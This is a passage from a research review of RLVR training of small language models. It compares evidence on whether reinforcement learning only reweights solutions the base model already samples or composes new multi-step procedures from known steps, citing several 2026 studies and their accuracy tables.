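*Select and Improve* found much less sign of new procedures. The study gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems in a number system with 11 elements, whose names changed from problem to problem. In some problems the model had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. The two strategies it could learn were working forward through the operations and working backward from the end.

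The researchers fine-tuned one model on forward solutions, one on backward solutions and one on a random mixture, using problems with two to five operations. They then applied RLVR using problems with six to nine operations. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on these longer problems before and after RLVR.

| Strategies taught | Find the result | Find the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
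| Backward | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

Before RLVR, the model that knew both strategies picked between them at random. Within about 40 training steps it learned which one suited each kind of problem, so this part of the gain is reweighting. RLVR also made the backward strategy far more reliable on long problems. But a model that knew only the wrong strategy for a problem did not discover the other one, and its accuracy stayed near the 9% it would get by guessing among 11 answers.

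Another test chained problems so that each answer fed into the next. RLVR extended the skill to chains of three to five if supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement if fine-tuning had included only separate problems. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results. One likely reason is that Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve many two-function problems given enough attempts, which gave RLVR successes to reward.

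### Measuring the parts and the whole separately

Qu proposes to predict such outcomes by measuring the base model in the two ways introduced at the start, on whole solutions ("effective full-solution support") and on individual steps ("atomic primitive coverage").

| Whole solutions | Individual steps | Qu's name for the case | Expected effect of RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within reach | Reliable | Amplification | Large gains on one attempt, smaller ones on many |
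| Too rare to sample | Reliable | Composition-limited | Gains only if training finds some complete solutions |
| Too rare to sample | Unreliable | Acquisition-limited | Little, until other training supplies the missing steps |

A fourth combination, in which the model solves the whole problem but fails on the individual steps, suggests a faulty test, memorised answers or a solution that uses different steps. Qu treats it as a reason to investigate rather than a type of learning.

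The measurement itself has four parts, all of which come before RLVR:

1. Get a correct solution from a person, a program or another model, and split it into steps.
2. Estimate pass@k for the whole problem at the largest affordable k, and check some of the successes for valid reasoning.
3. For each step, give the base model the correct intermediate result and tell it which operation to perform. The lowest success rate across the steps is the primitive coverage.
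4. Supply the first few steps of the solution and measure how often the model finishes the rest. Repeating this with more and more steps gives the "handoff curve".

A handoff curve can rise just because supplying steps shortens the problem. In the example of 50 steps at 80% each, supplying 40 of them raises the success rate from one in 70,000 to 11%, even though the model has no special trouble linking steps. A better test is to compare the success rate with the product of the separate step rates. A success rate far below that product indicates a problem with linking.

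Qu tested the idea on the two digit operations, using checkpoints that differed only in their supervised training. The table shows average success per attempt before and after RLVR.

| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6% | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, plus 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
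| F only, plus 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |

RLVR did not improve the two Qwen models even though they had mastered both operations, apparently because they never produced a complete solution to reward. It did improve Gemma, which had solved a few of the training problems beforehand. A hundred worked sequences were enough to make RLVR effective in all three models.

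The last row fits the second measurement poorly. These models almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, so their primitive coverage would classify them as acquisition-limited. Yet they used G correctly within some complete solutions, and RLVR improved them considerably. Qu accepts that the experiments don't yet show that primitive coverage predicts anything beyond what full-solution support does.

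Other experiments also indicate that RLVR needs some complete solutions to start from. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, had Qwen3-8B write short programs that transform coloured grids, given three input-output examples. After supervised training on one-operation programs, the model solved none of 500 two-operation problems with 512 attempts each, and RLVR never raised pass@64 above 1%. With 100 two-operation examples in the supervised data, pass@64 was 20.4%. RLVR raised this by 2.1 points, but the gain disappeared by 512 attempts.

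This task is harder to solve by chance than Yuan and colleagues' task, because their prompts name the functions. Here the model has to find a suitable pair among 119 operations, which allow up to 14,161 ordered pairs.

Ma and Anand also point out that some apparent compositions have shortcuts. Flipping a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as a single 180-degree rotation. A model they trained on two-operation programs of this kind solved at most 1% of genuine two-operation problems within 64 attempts. Yuan and colleagues' functions allow similar shortcuts, since sorting the letters of a reversed string gives the same result as sorting the original. Such cases could inflate scores on nested functions, but they can't easily explain why the model stopped ignoring the nesting.

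Rewarding complete solutions may still not be enough for a model to improve on a problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) examines mathematics problems that a model solved in fewer than 10% of attempts before RLVR. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, 30% of these problems stayed below 10% in all three training runs, even though the model sometimes solved them during training and received the reward. Another 26% improved consistently. The base model's likelihood for its correct solutions was about the same in both groups, so it couldn't be used to predict which problems would improve. The problems that didn't improve had less in common with the rest of the training set, as measured by how similarly training on them would change the model's parameters. Many of their correct answers also came from faulty reasoning.

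### Reweighting or construction

The reweighting interpretation is that RLVR finds complete solutions the base model occasionally produces and makes them common. The failures of the Qwen models, of Ma and Anand's one-operation model and of the model in *Select and Improve* that had never seen a chain all fit this interpretation. The construction interpretation is that RLVR assembles whole procedures from parts that the base model had only separately. The best evidence for this is the grammar study, where the model learned to solve problems at levels where its base model had failed more than 16,000 attempts.

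The formula for ideal reweighting can't distinguish between them. The grammar study used a penalty strength β of 0.001, so the formula multiplies the odds of a correct solution by e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴. Even an extremely rare solution would become almost certain. Yuan and colleagues used no penalty. If "reweighting" includes changes this large, it rules out practically nothing, for the same reason as strict support.

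A more useful test is whether someone could get the same result by choosing among a feasible number of the base model's own samples. The choice of strategy in *Select and Improve* passes easily, because the base model already used the right strategy about half the time. Levels 4 and 5 of the grammar fail, at least with the 256-token limit, because none of the 1,024 attempts per problem were correct.

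Both processes can occur in the same training run. In the grammar study, RLVR began by amplifying successes on problems that the model could sometimes solve. Because the model uses the same parameters for all problems, the resulting shortcuts became available on problems where the base model had no successes. Each update reweights the current model's own attempts, but after thousands of updates those attempts may no longer resemble the base model's, in which case "construction" is a fair description of the overall change.

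*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model may lack very little when RLVR fails to start. The researchers split problems into parts, had the model answer each part, and combined its answers into targets for the whole problem. A short round of supervised training on these targets could get RLVR started on tasks that combine skills the model already had, particularly where direct attempts rarely succeeded. The researchers supplied only the way to divide and recombine the problems.

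### From small tasks to large models

Small synthetic tasks are good for refuting general claims. The grammar study is a counterexample to the claim that RLVR can never make a model solve problems that its base model can't solve in practice. Qu's Qwen models are counterexamples to the claim that RLVR will combine any skills a model has already mastered. Both cases are much clearer than a result on competition mathematics could be, because the training data is known and the steps can be checked.

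These tasks can't show how often either outcome occurs in large models. A large model's pretraining covers a huge range of combinations, so it may rarely start with a success rate as low as the small models did. But real tasks can require hundreds of steps, and nobody can list all the valid ways to divide them up. Ma and Anand repeated their supervised experiments with models of 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters. With 100 two-operation examples, pass@64 rose from 17% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest, while training without genuine two-operation examples left it at 2% or less at every size. This suggests that size alone doesn't supply the missing combinations, but all three models were tested on the same artificial task.

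The length of training also limits what the negative results can show. Qu trained for 150 updates and *Select and Improve* for 500 to 1,000 steps, while macros in the grammar study began to spread only after about 5,000 iterations. The set-ups differ too much to compare these numbers directly. More training also can't help while every attempt fails, because GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. But if a model succeeds even occasionally, a short run may end before new combinations form.
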